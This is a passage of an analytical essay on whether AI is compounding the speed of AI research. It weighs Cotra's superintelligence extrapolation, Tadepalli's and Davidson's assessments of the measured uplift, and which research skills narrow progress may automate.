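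In the median filtered future, AI's research judgement had already matched a median human researcher's by September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with tests in which agents dropped good ideas after a few weak experiments. The model may have matched the measured speedup for the wrong reason. If the speedup came mostly from engineering and additional chips, judgement has further to improve than the model assumes, and the second phase would start later.

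### Cotra's extrapolation

In November 2026, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, five things would have to be true:

1. Anthropic's pace has about doubled, mainly because of AI.
2. Researchers there now get about ten times as much done with AI as without it.
3. Better models will raise this uplift further.
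4. The extra uplift will more than make up for harder discoveries and limited compute.
5. Faster AI research will lead to AI that is superhuman at other kinds of work too.

Cotra's own argument shows why the fourth is demanding. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. If the uplift stayed at ten, the pace would gradually fall back toward its old rate.

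How much the acceleration compounds also matters. The company whose models now gain 30 points a year needs six months for the next 15 points. If every 15 points double the pace, the following steps take three months, then six weeks, and so on, so that infinitely many steps fit into a year. If every 15 points raise the pace by 20%, the steps take six months, five months and a little over four. The models then gain about 34 points in the year, compared with 30 at a constant pace. The pace compounds in both cases, but only doubling gives anything like Cotra's result.

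Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, expects something closer to repeated doubling, with a twofold speedup leading to a fourfold and then an eightfold one. Linch sees no strong reason for research to stop speeding up, but a low *r* would be one, and a single doubling can't show how large the next step will be.

#### How large the uplift is

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that the uplift is close to tenfold. Under Greenblatt's assumptions about labor and compute, even a sevenfold uplift would mean that Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its frontier AI. Tadepalli suspects few people at Anthropic would agree. He also suggests that asking for a multiple encourages high answers, since someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to write "1,100% more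 productive".

OpenAI's researchers gave much lower answers when asked what they would give up, and Tadepalli converts these into an uplift of about 1.3. The question compared frontier AI with the older GPT-5.2, so this figure excludes the help GPT-5.2 already gave. The total uplift must be higher than 1.3, but it would reach ten only if GPT-5.2 were already very useful.

If the uplift is smaller, other factors must explain more of the acceleration. Tadepalli again points to experiment compute. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its old trend implied, that alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast.

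#### Whether the loop is strong enough

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings reveal about each one:

| Stage | Davidson's view after METR's report |
|---|---|
| Better models do more research work | Much stronger than expected |
| More research work raises total research effort | Stronger, but compute could still become the limit |
| More total effort produces better models | Slightly stronger |

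Davidson concludes that full automation will come sooner than he had thought, but that progress after it could still accelerate or fade. He thinks the doubling disproves the strictest claims about compute, because labor growth sped up and compute growth did not. This is only partly established, because Anthropic may also have given its researchers many more chips for tests. If it did, the doubling shows much less about what extra labor can do alone.

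#### Whether it would lead to superintelligence

Tadepalli's broadest objection is that METR's report concerns only AI research. An AI could become the best AI researcher in the world and still lack the data to match experts in other fields. The report therefore gives someone who already expected progress to stall in those fields no reason to change their mind. Lifland and colleagues disagree, and put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

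Other forecasters also disagree widely on dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's coauthors, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%. Ege Erdil, the sceptic in the debate, puts it at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Even 20% is high for a sceptic, given that the forecast covers only about two years.

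### Whether narrow progress fills its own gaps

Much of this disagreement is about whether faster research will produce new AI skills or only better versions of existing ones. In the terms of Tadepalli's model, improving the skills AI already has raises efficiency, and adding new skills raises capability. A loop that only improved existing skills would speed research up toward the limit set by the missing skills, and then stop accelerating it.

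Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, uses AI's progress on checkable problems to predict what will happen in AI research. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Linch similarly takes the doubling as strong evidence that AI research resembles mathematics more than running a business, which AI still can't do alone. But METR measured the doubling on well-specified tasks, so it is only weak evidence that AI helps produce the other skills.

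Partial automation could keep accelerating research in several ways. A better pre-training method may improve many abilities, including some that nobody was working on. Faster engineering also makes practice material easier to build. For example, to teach a model to read ambiguous results, agents could generate thousands of simulated experiments, some with a real effect and some with only noise, and score the model on telling them apart. As the remaining human tasks become the main obstacle, a company also gains more from automating them than from speeding up engineering further.

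Some skills need feedback that fast engineering can't provide. Suppose a model needs 1,000 graded examples to learn a skill. If a program can do the grading, agents might produce the examples in an afternoon. If an expert needs an hour to grade each one, the grading takes 25 working weeks, or five weeks for a team of five. But if each example is the outcome of a frontier training run and a company completes four runs a year, collecting the examples takes 250 years.

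Narrow progress will probably help automate some of the research skills that narrow systems still lack, starting with choosing the next small experiment and interpreting its results, where feedback comes within hours or days. Skills that depend on experts' opinions should follow more slowly because experts' time is limited. Automating decisions about what to scale up may have to wait until small runs reliably predict large ones, or until general improvements let models learn from far fewer examples.

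Anthropic could check this with the detailed ratings behind its automation index. It publishes only the overall shares, so Tadepalli's paper had to rely on time horizons. Publishing the ratings for each category twice a year would show whether the least automated tasks are catching up. If the share of work led by AI rose from 26% to 60% while choosing projects and approving training runs became no more automated, Anthropic would get faster at what AI already does well but would still have to wait for people to do the rest.
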